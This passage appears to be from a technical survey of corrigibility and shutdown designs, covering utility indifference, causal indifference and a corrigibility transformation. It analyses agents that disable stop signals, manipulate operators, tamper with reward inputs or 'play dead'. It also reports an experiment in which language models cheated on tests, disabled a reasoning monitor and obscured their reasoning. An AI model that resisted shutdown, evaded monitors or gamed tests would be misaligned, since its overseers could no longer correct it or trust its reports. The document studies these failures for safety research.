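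Relaxing the requirement can give a maximizing agent a reason to randomize. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximizes a reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution as constraints. A softmax policy that is able to refuse can't meet the obedience constraint exactly, so a designer might replace the required probability of 1 with $1-\varepsilon$. An exact maximizer will then refuse as often as the constraint allows if refusing increases its expected reward. On the direct route of the stop-signal task, it would refuse a fraction $\varepsilon$ of signals, which raises its value from 5 to $5+5\varepsilon$. Because it has nothing else to base the choice on, it would have to randomize to refuse at that rate.

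### Many requests

The bound above is for one request. If an agent refuses each request independently with probability 0.001, the probability of at least one refusal in 1,000 requests is

$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 0.63.$$

Keeping that probability below 1% would require a refusal rate of about one in 100,000. Even a rate of one in 1,000 is optimistic for some language models, which resisted shutdown in most runs of an experiment that Thorstad reviews.

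If a whole-policy mixture draws "always refuse" with probability 0.001 and "always obey" otherwise, the probability of at least one refusal stays at 0.001, but drawing "always refuse" produces 1,000 refusals. In both cases, the expected number of refusals is 1, so if each refusal adds $\Delta$ to the loss, the expected loss is $\Delta$.

The two agents differ in how harmful they are when the harms from refusals don't add up in this way. If a single refusal causes an irreversible disaster, the chance of disaster is 63% with independent refusals and 0.1% with the mixture. If a refusal does little harm and the operators can ask again, the mixture is worse, because repeating the request doesn't help. The refusal rate alone therefore isn't enough to compare two agents.

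### Non-obstruction and unlimited losses

Human control also means that people can change their minds. Carey and Everitt express this as *non-obstruction*, an idea they take from the researcher Alexander Turner. They keep the agent's policy fixed, replace the human's utility function with a new one, $g^U$, and replace the human's way of deciding when to request shutdown with a new one, $g^H$. The policy is non-obstructive for a set of such changes if, after each of them, the human does at least as well as if the agent had shut down: $\mathbb{E}[U]\ge\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}]$. (The paper prints a strict inequality, but its proof establishes only this weaker one.)

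Some changes would make the test unfair, such as one that makes the human stop paying attention. Carey and Everitt therefore consider only changes that preserve vigilance, meaning that a human who was vigilant in a given run remains so after the change. They prove that a policy is non-obstructive for all such changes if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. The policy doesn't have to be cautious, because the test compares it with shutdown rather than with zero utility, so an agent that has made itself indispensable can still pass.

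Shutdown alignment isn't enough. Suppose the user of the manipulative chatbot comes to care only about being obeyed. The chatbot still does the opposite of what the user says, so the expected utility is −1, compared with 0 for shutdown.

One direction of the theorem follows from the earlier proof. Changing the human's habits can't affect how the agent responds to an imposed request, so obedience still holds after the change. Vigilance still holds by assumption. Together, obedience and vigilance imply that the human does at least as well as under shutdown.

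For the other direction, suppose the human is vigilant but the agent would refuse a request in some situation with positive probability. We can change the human's habits so that they request shutdown in that situation, and change their utility so that every refusal lowers it by $\alpha$. The human is still vigilant. Because $\alpha$ can be arbitrarily large, some value makes the agent worse than shutdown, however rarely it refuses.

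The stop-signal task shows how the numbers work. On the direct route, no signal comes half the time and the human gains 10 from the finished task. In the other half, the agent refuses the signal with probability $\varepsilon$, at a cost of $\alpha$. Compared with shutdown, the human's expected gain is

$$\tfrac12\cdot 10-\tfrac12\,\varepsilon\alpha \;=\; 5-\tfrac12\,\varepsilon\alpha.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.001$, this is negative once $\alpha$ exceeds 10,000. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, the threshold is 10 million. Reducing the refusal rate raises the threshold, which stays finite unless the rate is zero.

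The theorem also holds for stochastic policies, but any approximate version, in which a nearly obedient agent is nearly non-obstructive, fails. Carey and Everitt give this as their reason for such a strict definition. If the agent disobeys occasionally, even in response to requests that nobody makes in practice, there are possible worlds in which the human is harmed because they couldn't control it. They acknowledge that vigilance with probability one is a strict requirement, and leave open when existing methods come "close enough to ensure safety in practice".

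A natural reply is that real losses have limits. In any single shutdown problem of the kind they define, utilities take finitely many values, so some $\Delta$ always exists. Losses become unlimited only because the theorem covers every possible utility function. If we consider only changes after which a refusal costs at most $\Delta$, the argument from the previous bound gives, for all of them at once,

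$$\mathbb{E}[U]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}]-\varepsilon\Delta.$$

This requires obedience as the full definition states it, with the request imposed from outside. Rarely refusing the requests people make now isn't enough, because people whose habits change may make requests in situations where nobody did before.

The graded version is more useful when $\Delta$ is small. For a chatbot that keeps talking for another minute, it is nearly as good as the original. It is weakest for the problem Thorstad singles out, shutting down an agent whose actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe, because $\Delta$ is then as large as it can be. Since the bound depends only on the product $\varepsilon\Delta$, restricting an agent's access so that a refusal can do only a tenth as much damage improves the bound as much as making refusals ten times rarer.

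### When the agent's values contain errors

So far $\varepsilon$ has been an assumption. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) derives a bound on the failure rate of an agent that has learned its values imperfectly. In the one-round version, an assistant can act immediately, which disables its off switch; turn itself off; or propose an action and wait for the human to allow or stop it. Its score is a weighted sum of five parts that reward waiting, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The task part lies between $-B$ and $B$. The weights $\alpha_1>\dots>\alpha_5$ are far enough apart that success at the task can't compensate for failing to wait.

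The bound depends on how much waiting is worth. Waiting instead of acting raises the first part from −1 to 1, a gain of $2\alpha_1$. In the worst case, the part for truthfulness falls from 1 to −1 at the same time, the part for reversibility from 0 to −1, and the task part from $B$ to $-B$. Waiting therefore wins by at least

$$m_1=2\alpha_1-2\alpha_3-\alpha_4-2B\alpha_5,$$

which the weights must make positive. If the assistant fails to wait with probability $p$, it could raise its expected score by at least $p\,m_1$ by always waiting. An assistant whose score is within $e$ of the best possible must then have $p\,m_1\le e$, so $p\le e/m_1$. Lying and irreversible effects have margins $m_2$ and $m_3$ of their own. Adding the three gives

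$$P(\text{failure})\;\le\;(e_{\text{plan}}+4e_{\text{model}})\Big(\frac1{m_1}+\frac1{m_2}+\frac1{m_3}\Big),$$

where $e_{\text{plan}}$ is how far the assistant falls short of the best score, and $e_{\text{model}}$ is the largest error in its learned score.

With margins of at least 10 and a total error of 0.01, the assistant fails at most 0.3% of the time. Multiplying every weight by ten wouldn't normally lower this bound, because it would multiply the errors too. The argument compares only average scores, so it covers stochastic policies. If the human is vigilant and shutdown is harmless on average, the expected task utility is at least $-B$ times the bound on the failure rate, which has the same form as $-\varepsilon\Delta$.

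The assumption about $e_{\text{model}}$ is demanding because the theorem limits the error in every possible history, whereas Nayebi's abstract refers to mean-squared error. Suppose a learned score is off by 10 in one history in 10,000 and exact in all the others. Its mean-squared error is only 0.01, but its $e_{\text{model}}$ is 10, so the bound is useless when the margins are 10.

The guarantee weakens quickly over several rounds. With discount factor $\gamma$ and $T$ rounds, the failure bound contains the factor

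$$1+\gamma^{-1}+\gamma^{-2}+\dots+\gamma^{-(T-1)}.$$

For $\gamma=0.3$ and ten rounds, this is about 73,000. It is so large because, with discounting, a violation in round $t$ (counting from zero) lowers the total score by only about $\gamma^t$ times the margin. An agent can therefore be very close to optimal overall and still fail often near the end. The proof also needs $\gamma$ below 1/2, and sometimes lower, unless the designer limits the size of later rewards.

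Nayebi's multi-round guarantee of non-negative benefit is even more fragile. It requires the average task utility in safe runs to be at least $B$ even in the worst case. Since $B$ is the highest possible value, the condition can hold only if that average is exactly $B$, and the formula then allows no error.

### When the environment changes

Nayebi's bound concerns imperfect agents in a fixed environment. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, instead change the environment and ask whether an agent that shuts down in testing will also shut down in a slightly different deployment. They use an MDP with a set of safe states, such as shutdown, that the agent cannot leave.

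One of their theorems concerns nearly optimal policies. Suppose that in one environment, every policy whose value is within some margin of optimal reaches a safe state in at most $N$ steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within half that margin of optimal does so in at most $N+1$ steps on average. Two environments are similar if their states can be matched so that the same actions in matched states bring similar rewards and lead to similar states.

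The theorem requires that no other state closely resemble a safe one. Without this condition, an agent may "play dead". To show this, Gunter and colleagues add a state almost identical to shutdown, except that the agent can escape from it with a small probability at each step. They then redirect every transition into shutdown to this new state. The environment has barely changed by their measure, yet the nearly optimal policies never shut down.

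Their other theorem is for a fixed policy, such as a language model, whose action probabilities change smoothly with its input. Here they drop the requirement of probability one, because a language model typically gives every output some positive probability and they don't want to call every such model unsafe. They measure safety by the probability of eventually reaching a safe state. For small enough changes to the environment, this probability falls by at most the size of the change times

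$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\Big(1+\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\Big)\,|S_{\text{safe}}|,$$

where $|S_{\text{safe}}|$ is the number of safe states and $\lambda$, a number below 1, is closer to 1 the longer the agent tends to run before it settles. With one safe state, the factor is 110 for $\lambda=0.9$ and 10,100 for $\lambda=0.99$. Agents that take a long time to shut down thus have much weaker guarantees. The size of the change also grows with the number of states, which is enormous for a language model, and Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the changes their theorems allow may be too small to be useful.

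Eventual shutdown is also a much weaker requirement than obedience, especially for an agent that randomizes at each step. If people keep asking, an agent that independently refuses each request with probability 0.999 will eventually shut down with probability one, after 1,000 requests on average. Gunter and colleagues point out that, similarly, adding a tiny chance of shutdown to every step makes any environment count as safe. Their framework allows a stricter definition of safe states, such as only those in which the agent shut down within five minutes of deployment. With one request a minute, the agent that refuses 99.9% of the time would meet that deadline in about 0.5% of runs.

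## Dealing with ties between equally good actions

An agent that maximizes its objective perfectly can still disable its own stop signal if the objective gives disabling the signal and leaving it alone exactly the same score. Utility indifference creates such ties deliberately, because it works by removing any difference in score between being stopped and carrying on. The agent's behavior then depends on how it chooses among tied actions, and it may well choose at random.

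### How utility indifference compensates an agent

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI rigged with explosives and a person holding the detonator. If the AI would lose utility by being destroyed, it has a reason to seize the detonator before misbehaving. Armstrong proposed changing the AI's utility function $u$ so that an explosion does not change its expected utility.

Let $X$ be a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, that sets off the explosives if $X=1$ and leaves them alone if $X=0$. Take any history up to that event. Let $U(E_1)$ be the average utility of the worlds that continue this history with $X=1$, and $U(E_0)$ the average for $X=0$. The new utility $v$ equals $u$ when $X=0$, and when $X=1$ it is

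$$v=u-U(E_1)+U(E_0).$$

The average of $v$ over the worlds with an explosion is then $U(E_1)-U(E_1)+U(E_0)=U(E_0)$, the same as without one. Armstrong proved that, before $X$ happens, the AI makes the same decisions whatever the probability of an explosion.

In the 2015 shutdown problem, the agent's first action $a_1$ can change the probability that the programmers press the button, so Soares and colleagues let the compensation depend on that action. If nobody presses, the agent receives its normal utility $U_N$. If somebody does, it receives $U_S+f(a_1)$, where $U_S$ is a utility function that rewards shutting down and

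$$f(a_1)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press};a_1]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid\text{press};a_1].$$

The first term adds what the agent would have expected without a press, so the agent has no reason to prevent the press. The second subtracts what the agent expects to gain from shutting down, so it has no reason to cause a press.

In the stop-signal task, let $U_S$ be 1 for shutting down and 0 for refusing. On the direct route, the compensation is $10-1=9$. When a signal comes, the agent scores $1+9=10$ by accepting and $0+9=9$ by refusing, so it accepts. The direct route has an expected value of $\tfrac12\cdot10+\tfrac12\cdot10=10$, which would be the same if the signal came nine times in ten. The detour has an expected value of 9. The agent therefore takes the direct route and shuts down when signalled, as its designers want.

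The general result is that the expected utility of a first action is

$$\mathbb{E}[U;a_1]=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press};a_1].$$

The agent's expected utility no longer depends on the probability of a press, so Soares and colleagues concluded that the agent won't sacrifice any $U_N$, however little, to change that probability.

The agent also won't accept any loss in $U_N$ to keep its ability to shut down. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery, and making the machines obey stop commands would lower $U_N$ from 10 to 9.99. Without those commands, pressing the shutdown button would leave the machines running, an outcome worth −1,000 under $U_S$. The compensation for leaving them out is $10-(-1000)=1010$, so the agent expects $-1000+1010=10$ after a press. It would expect only 9.99 if it included the commands, so it leaves them out. If including them didn't lower $U_N$, the two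 designs would tie.

Arbital's article *Utility indifference* traces this failure to the minus sign in front of $U_S$, because anything that makes shutdown go badly also raises the compensation. Recalculating the compensation as time passes doesn't remove the problem. Either the agent disapproves of the compensation its later self will use, or it takes those later values into account and the losses cancel again.

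The compensation for shutting down must also be based on the right alternative. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines an agent that is compensated with the value it would expect once it has reached a state where the button is pressed. This agent may still have a reason to avoid such states, because they can be worse than others even for an agent that keeps running. The paper suggests giving the agent the value it would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether.

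### A detour that costs nothing

If the detour carries no penalty, both routes are worth 10 to the compensated agent. (No signal can come after the detour, so $f$ is undefined there, but the agent would receive $f$ only if a signal came.) An agent that flips a coin between the routes disables the signal in half of all runs. It has no incentive to prevent or cause the signal, so it satisfies the second and third items of the 2015 list.

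An action that made the signal certain to come would also tie, if it didn't affect the task. Manipulation can tie with waiting too. Suppose the operators are about to give an agent a new task, and the agent could persuade them to make the same change a minute earlier with the same final result. An objective that scores only final results gives waiting and persuading the same score, so an agent that picks between them at random will sometimes persuade.

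Exact ties between unrelated actions are unlikely when rewards are finely graded. But the stop-signal task gives a reward of 10 for finishing by any route, and indifference removes the only reason to prefer one of the two routes. Near ties also matter if the planner makes small errors. If it misjudges values by up to 0.01, a detour that is worse by 0.001 may look better or worse than the direct route, depending on the error.

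Armstrong's own argument relied on interference having a disadvantage. He expected an indifferent AI that decided to misbehave to leave the explosives alone because that plan would be simpler and less likely to fail. Holtman's argument relies on a similar disadvantage. In one of his examples, people can replace a paperclip-making agent's reward function through an input terminal. The agent can either make 10 paperclips or make none and enter a new reward function that yields $10^{10000}$ at the next step. An ordinary planner tampers with the terminal. Holtman's counterfactual planner scores all future steps by the present reward function, so it gains nothing later from tampering and prefers to make the 10 paperclips. If it could tamper and still make the 10 paperclips, tampering and not tampering would tie.

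Holtman points out that this agent might also dismantle the terminal for scrap metal, since it is indifferent to the signal but can still use the terminal's parts. He suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and supplying spare parts and scrap nearby, so that the agent always has an easier source.

A designer could instead add a penalty for disabling the signal. Soares and colleagues objected to penalties for agents that already gain from resisting, because they have a reason to search for methods the penalty doesn't cover. An indifferent agent has no such reason, so even a small penalty makes the methods the designer lists worse than good behavior. Any unlisted method remains tied with good behavior, and the agent may still pick it by chance. Nayebi's heavily weighted reward for keeping the switch working avoids such ties, but it also depends on recognizing every way of breaking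 the switch.

### How definitions treat ties

Holtman defines the optimal policy with an "argmax" operator that always returns the same policy if several are equally good. This makes the agent's behavior well defined, but doesn't specify which of the tied policies the operator returns. If the detour carries no penalty, the agent might always go direct or always disable the signal. An agent that always disables the signal is worse than one that flips a coin, though a single test would reveal it. The agent's choice may also change over its lifetime, because Holtman's agents plan again at each step with their latest learned model, and a slight change to the model can turn a tie into a small preference either way.

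Alexander Turner, whose idea of non-obstruction Carey and Everitt adopted, calls an agent *weakly corrigible* to a correction if at least one of its optimal policies allows it, and *strictly corrigible* if all of them do. A strictly corrigible agent therefore allows the correction however it breaks ties between optimal policies, even at random. An agent that is only weakly corrigible may prevent the correction, depending on how it breaks ties.

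Strict corrigibility is hard to get from rewards for outcomes. Suppose an agent will end up in room A, B or C, and its reward depends only on the room. A correction would send it to room A, but it can disable the correction and then go to any room. If A has the highest reward, allowing the correction is optimal, but disabling it and walking to A is equally good, so the agent is only weakly corrigible. It can be weakly corrigible to corrections toward each of the three rooms only if all three have the same reward, and then every policy is optimal.

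The designer could reward every corrected outcome more than every uncorrected one. That achieves strict corrigibility when people intend to correct the agent, but when they don't, the agent gains by manipulating them into correcting it.

Hudson compares whole sets of actions. For a goal $G$ and a state $s$, take every action that at least one optimal policy chooses with positive probability. Then change the world so that, in some chosen set of states, a proper update signal leaves the agent's goal as it was, and take the set again. The goal is corrigible if the two sets are equal for every state and every choice of where goals persist:

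$$\{a:\exists\,\pi^*_G,\ \pi^*_G(a\mid s)>0\}=\{a:\exists\,\pi^{*(P_C)}_G,\ \pi^{*(P_C)}_G(a\mid s)>0\}.$$

Here $P_C$ stands for the altered world, and shutdown counts as an update to the goal of shutting down. Since the sets contain everything any optimal policy might do, the definition doesn't depend on how an agent breaks ties.

To apply it to the stop-signal task, we let the agent choose its route and its response to a signal together. With the original goal and a detour that reduces the total by 1, the only optimal choice is to go direct and refuse the signal, which earns 10. If a signal couldn't change the agent's goal, going direct and accepting it would also earn 10. The two sets of optimal choices differ, so the goal isn't corrigible.

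Now score the agent as if the signal could not come, and make the detour free again. The definitions disagree about its choice of route:

| Treatment of ties | Result with a free detour |
|---|---|
| Holtman's fixed choice | The agent disables the signal always or never |
| Weak corrigibility | Satisfied, because going direct is optimal |
| Strict corrigibility | Not satisfied, because the detour is optimal too |
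| Hudson's equal sets | Satisfied, because both routes are optimal in both worlds |

Accepting and refusing tie under this score in both worlds, so Hudson's definition counts the goal as corrigible even though an agent that pursues it may refuse every signal. To close this gap, his construction adds the bonus for accepting.

### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson's method turns a goal $G$, made up of a reward function and a discount factor, into a new goal $G_C$. It assumes that $G$ is "basic", meaning that its rewards don't depend on which goal the agent has. The construction has four steps.

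1. Make the goal short-sighted. The new reward for an action is $Q_G(s,a)$, the total discounted reward that the original goal would predict after that action, and the new discount factor is 0. The agent now looks only one step ahead, but the predictions still cover the long term, so it makes the same choices as before, including choices that protect its goal.

2. Give the agent a free way to refuse. Each action becomes a pair: a base action $a$, such as a route, and a bit that is 0 to refuse updates or 1 to accept them. Write $a_0$ and $a_1$ for the two versions. Once refusing is free, paying to prevent an update is a waste.

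3. Score both versions by the value of refusing, $Q_G(s,a_0)$. The agent now ranks base actions as if no update could take effect, and is indifferent about the bit.

4. Add a bonus $\delta>0$ for accepting.

The resulting reward is

$$R_C(s,a_i,s')=Q_G^{\pi^{**}}(s,a_0)+\delta\cdot\mathbb{1}(i=1),\qquad\gamma_C=0,$$

where $\mathbb{1}(i=1)$ is 1 if the agent accepts and 0 if it refuses. The policy $\pi^{**}$ in the prediction is one that goes on pursuing $G$. Without this detail, the agent would choose its base action to allow for having a different goal, $G_C$, at later steps.

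In the stop-signal task, with the detour costing 1 again, the scores are:

| Option | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Direct, accept | 5 | 10 + δ |
| Detour, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Detour, accept | 9 | 9 + δ |

The agent receives the bonus for choosing to accept, whether or not a signal comes. It therefore gains nothing by seeking signals out, unlike an agent that is rewarded each time it shuts down. The construction also avoids the dilemma of the three rooms, because the bonus depends on the agent's choice and not on the outcome. Hudson proves that, if the agent has a rich enough set of actions, only goals that depend on more than consequences in this way can be "interruptible", meaning that people can also override an action partway through.

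The first part of his main theorem is that $G_C$ is corrigible for every basic goal $G$. $G_C$ scores every action one step ahead by the value of refusing updates. Guaranteeing that goals persist makes no difference to an agent that refuses updates anyway, so the scores, and hence the sets of optimal actions, are the same in both worlds. The argument also holds with $\delta=0$.

The second part concerns performance. It assumes that the agent's goal affects the world only through the probability of an update. Take any policy $\pi^*_G$ that is optimal for the original goal, keep its probabilities for base actions, and always accept:

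$$\pi'(a_1\mid s)=\pi^*_G(a_0\mid s)+\pi^*_G(a_1\mid s).$$

This policy is optimal for $G_C$, and up to the first update signal it earns the same reward under $G$ as the original policy. The formula covers only those stochastic policies that randomize among tied actions, because any policy it covers must be optimal.

By the theorem, $\pi'$ is *an* optimal policy for $G_C$, but there may be others when base actions tie. With a free detour, one optimal policy for the original goal takes the detour and always earns 10. The corresponding $\pi'$ takes the detour and accepts, and also earns 10. But an agent with the transformed goal might go direct instead, which is better for safety but earns only 5 on average before any signal, because half its runs end with a signal. The guarantee of equal performance holds if both agents break ties between base actions in the same way.

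Hudson acknowledges in a footnote that actions that prevent updates without any loss to the agent "are not strictly disincentivized", so designers need to ensure that disrupting the channel for update signals leaves the agent worse off. The transformed goal is thus strict about the bit, since every optimal policy accepts, but only weakly corrigible when the agent can block the signal without loss.

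In an extension to subagents, the designer lists the actions that create agents without the same property and subtracts a penalty $\delta_P$ from their value before applying the transformation. The penalty must exceed the difference between the highest and lowest values of $Q_G$, so that no such action can be optimal. Hudson leaves open how to draw up the list in general, but suggests that for now it could consist of training neural networks on incorrigible goals.

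### How large the bonus must be for a softmax policy

For an exact maximizer, any positive $\delta$ will do, because $10+\delta$ is greater than 10 even if $\delta$ is a billionth. A softmax policy responds to the size of the difference. The transformed score is a sum of one number for the route and another for the bit, so at temperature $\tau$ the policy in effect makes two independent draws:

$$P(\text{refuse})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\delta/\tau}},\qquad P(\text{detour})=\frac{1}{1+e^{c/\tau}},$$

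where $c$ is the cost of the detour. With $\tau=1$ and $c=1$:

| Bonus δ | Refuses | Takes the detour | Can't be stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 26.9% | 61.6% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 26.9% | 46.6% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 26.9% | 27.4% |

The last column is the probability that the agent either disables the signal or would refuse it. Raising $\delta$ can't bring this probability below 26.9%, because the bonus has no effect on the choice of route.

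Keeping the refusal rate at or below $\varepsilon$ requires a bonus of at least $\tau\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is $6.9\tau$ for one refusal in 1,000 and $27.6\tau$ for one in a trillion. A large bonus has little downside in theory, since it is the same for every base action and doesn't distort the task. The same formula gives the disadvantage that the detour needs, but the designer has to build that disadvantage into the world or the original goal.

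The number of ways to disable the signal also matters. If there are 20, and each lowers the score by 1, a softmax policy at temperature 1 uses one of them 88% of the time. To reduce that to one run in 1,000, each would have to lower the score by 9.9. The penalty for creating incorrigible subagents must exceed the span by a similar margin. If it exceeds the span by only 1, the best such action may score just 1 below the best permitted action, and the same policy would choose it about 37% as often.

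Lowering the temperature helps when the actions' scores differ. At $\tau=0.1$, the agent takes the detour in about one of every 22,000 runs if the detour lowers its score by 1. If the detour doesn't change the score, the agent takes it half the time at every temperature.

Softmax policies arise naturally in training because many methods encourage exploration by adding a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that this bonus makes the optimal policy unique. For a goal that looks one step ahead, the optimal policy is the softmax policy whose temperature is the weight on entropy. This policy gives tied actions equal probability. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that it approaches a uniform distribution over the best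 actions as the temperature approaches zero. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a training scheme that converges in this limit.

For an agent that plans many steps ahead, an entropy bonus can undo utility indifference. Suppose that a running agent has ten more steps with four equally good actions at each, while a stopped agent can do only one thing. Running is then worth an extra $\tau\ln4$ per step. On the direct route, where an automatic stop ends half the runs at the start, the agent expects $5\tau\ln4$ of this bonus. On a free detour it expects $10\tau\ln4$. If the compensation covers only the lost task reward, the odds in favor of the detour are

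$$e^{5\tau\ln4/\tau}=4^5=1024\text{ to }1,$$

whatever the temperature. The agent disables the signal 99.9% of the time, although the task reward gives it no reason to. Including the entropy bonus in the compensation restores the tie. Hudson's construction doesn't have this problem, because it scores both routes as if the agent kept running.

Developers often train language models with a different term, a penalty for moving away from a base model $\pi_0$. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimal policy for such training:

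$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(y\mid x)/\beta},$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the output, $R$ the reward and $\beta$ the weight on the penalty. The odds of refusing are then the base model's odds multiplied by $e^{-\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta=5$ and $\beta=1$, a base model that refuses half the time ends up refusing 0.7% of the time, and one that refuses 90% of the time ends up at 5.7%.

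*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, states the same rule in terms of the ratio between the probabilities of two outputs. If their rewards are equal, training leaves the ratio unchanged. So if the base model disabled the signal four times as often as it left the signal alone, the trained model will do the same when both actions earn the same reward.

### Experiments with the transformation

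Hudson tested the transformation in two grid worlds and on language models. The first grid world was the one described earlier, with a second tile and button added. Each tile had a 90% chance of shutting the agent down. Only one tile was a proper channel for shutdown, and the agent could choose to ignore it. The agent was supposed to disable only the improper tile, then head for the target and accept any shutdown from the proper tile. Reaching the target was worth 32, and the bonus $\delta$ was 8.

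Hudson trained 64 agents with each of five methods. When both tiles were active at the start, 89% of the agents with the transformed goal accepted a shutdown, close to the 90% of runs in which one would come. None of them refused, and 3% disabled the proper tile. Only 6% of agents accepted a shutdown after ordinary training, compared with 6% when shutting down earned a reward of 2 and 9% when it earned 128. Among agents that had no way to refuse, 62.5% disabled the proper tile, as the stop-signal task would suggest.

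Hudson evaluated these agents at temperature 0, where each takes its highest-ranked action. The results therefore show which action the agents ranked first after training, but give little evidence of how often an agent would refuse if it sampled its actions. Disabling a tile also took extra steps, each of which reduced the final reward by about 5% under a discount factor of 0.95, so the experiment didn't include a detour that left the reward unchanged.

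In the second grid, agents collected ripe and unripe fruit. Picking an unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update to a policy that avoids unripe fruit. With $\delta=2$, the transformed goal led to acceptance rates of 95% to 98%, depending on how much fruit there was, compared with about 5% for ordinary training. A reward of 64 for each accepted update worked nearly as well when fruit was plentiful, at 96%, but the rate fell to 74% when fruit was scarce. Agents trained with that reward often ignored ripe fruit next to them to look for supervised fruit. Hudson also compared each agent's action probabilities with those of a policy trained without update signals, and the transformed goal produced the closest match. This comparison is better evidence about a stochastic policy than a list of top-ranked actions, although it doesn't vary $\delta$ or the temperature.

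The language-model experiment used 64 programming problems whose tests are impossible to pass honestly. The prompt told the models to cheat and warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and block the code if it detected an intention to cheat. Hudson gave each problem to Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo under three prompts. The first set the goal of passing the tests without getting caught. The second added that the model could turn off the monitor by writing a short settings file. The third kept that option but replaced the goal with a verbal version of the transformation.

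| | No way to disable | Can disable | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled the monitor | 0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Obscured its reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |
| Cheated on the tests | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |

The fall from 73.4% to 1.0% is large, and the models kept cheating at the same rate, as the transformation predicts for the original task. However, the prompt told them to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor", so a model that simply follows instructions would produce the same result. The prompt contained no predicted values and no bonus, so the experiment can't show how large $\delta$ must be.

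In theory, the free refusal in the second step of the construction should make the detour pointless. Disabling the monitor corresponds to that refusal, and obscuring one's reasoning corresponds to the detour. But letting the models disable the monitor did not change the rate of obscured reasoning, which stayed at about 17%. Nearly all of the obscured reasoning came from Kimi-K2.5, which obscured its reasoning in 47% of cases even though it disabled the monitor on 87.5% of problems. The rate fell only under the transformed goal, but that prompt also dropped the instruction to avoid getting caught, which could explain the fall by itself.

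The 1.0% average comes from two cases in 192 attempts, both from Kimi-K2.5. The other two models never disabled the monitor under the transformed goal, but with only 64 attempts each, their true rates could be as high as about 4.6% at the 95% confidence level. Because each model attempted each problem only once, we also can't tell from the data whether a model disables the monitor 3% of the time on every problem or every time on two of them. The rate may also depend on the sampling temperature, which Hudson doesn't report.

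## Conditioning on events and actions that may never occur

The compensation term in utility indifference is an average over runs in which the button is pressed, so it is undefined after an action that makes a press impossible. Any objective that conditions on an event can have the same problem when the event has probability zero. Deterministic policies give probability zero to every action but one, so conditioning on any other action is undefined. Designers can avoid the problem by intervening instead of conditioning, or by making the event happen at random at a rate the agent can't change.

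### Averages over no cases

The average of a quantity $Y$ given an event $A$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid A]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[Y\cdot\mathbb{1}_A]}{P(A)},$$

where $\mathbb{1}_A$ is 1 if $A$ happens and 0 otherwise. If $P(A)=0$, the numerator is zero too, and 0/0 has no value. A program that has to return a number will return whatever default its author chose.

That default can determine what the agent does. A utility-indifferent agent values a first action at $\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press}]$. Suppose the agent in the stop-signal task had a first action that guaranteed the signal. No run without a signal would remain after that action, so the program would assign it a default value $x$. The agent would avoid the action if $x=0$, but if $x=11$ it would prefer the action to the direct route, which is worth 10.

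Carey and Everitt's guarantee for utility indifference therefore assumes that every instruction has positive probability under every policy. This includes policies the agent will reject, since it has to score them first. Making the agent randomize between routes doesn't help, because "always take the detour" is still one of the policies it compares. The randomness has to come from the environment, for example from a signal that still arrives once in 1,000 runs after the detour.

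### Intervening on the instruction

Causal indifference, which Taylor (2016) analyzed in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, replaces "given that someone pressed the button" with "if we set the button to pressed". In Carey and Everitt's version, the agent maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[R^N\mid\mathrm{do}(H=1)]+\mathbb{E}[R^S\mid\mathrm{do}(H=0)],$$

where $H=0$ is a shutdown request, $R^N$ is the task reward and $R^S$ is a penalty of $k$ for failing to shut down. An intervention overrides whatever normally determines $H$, so both terms have a value under every policy. The agent also gains nothing by changing the probability of a request.

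Unlike utility indifference, this objective rewards the agent for keeping its ability to shut down. In the earlier example of an agent that writes software for heavy machinery, including stop commands lowers the task value from 10 to 9.99, and omitting them makes shutdown worth −1,000. If a proper shutdown is worth 0, including the commands now scores $9.99+0=9.99$, and omitting them scores $10-1000=-990$.

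Whether the agent is penalized depends on where it interferes. If it cuts the wire that carries the human's request, then under $\mathrm{do}(H=0)$ the request still exists, the agent fails to shut down, and it incurs the penalty $k$. If it talks the human out of asking, the intervention overrides the persuasion and the agent incurs no penalty. Carey and Everitt give an example in which manipulating the human increases the agent's reward. Under both utility indifference and causal indifference, the agent chooses to manipulate, and the human sometimes fails to request a shutdown they want. The human's expected utility is −1/4, which is worse than if the agent had shut down.

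Carey and Everitt prove that causal indifference yields a shutdown instructable policy for a large enough $k$ if the optimal policies ensure vigilance and caution and some obedient policy exists. Their proof needs a repair for stochastic policies. It chooses $k$ to exceed a bound that divides by each disobedient policy's probability of refusing. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so one of them has the smallest positive refusal probability, and a large enough $k$ exists. Stochastic policies can refuse with arbitrarily small positive probability, so no $k$ exceeds the bound for all of them.

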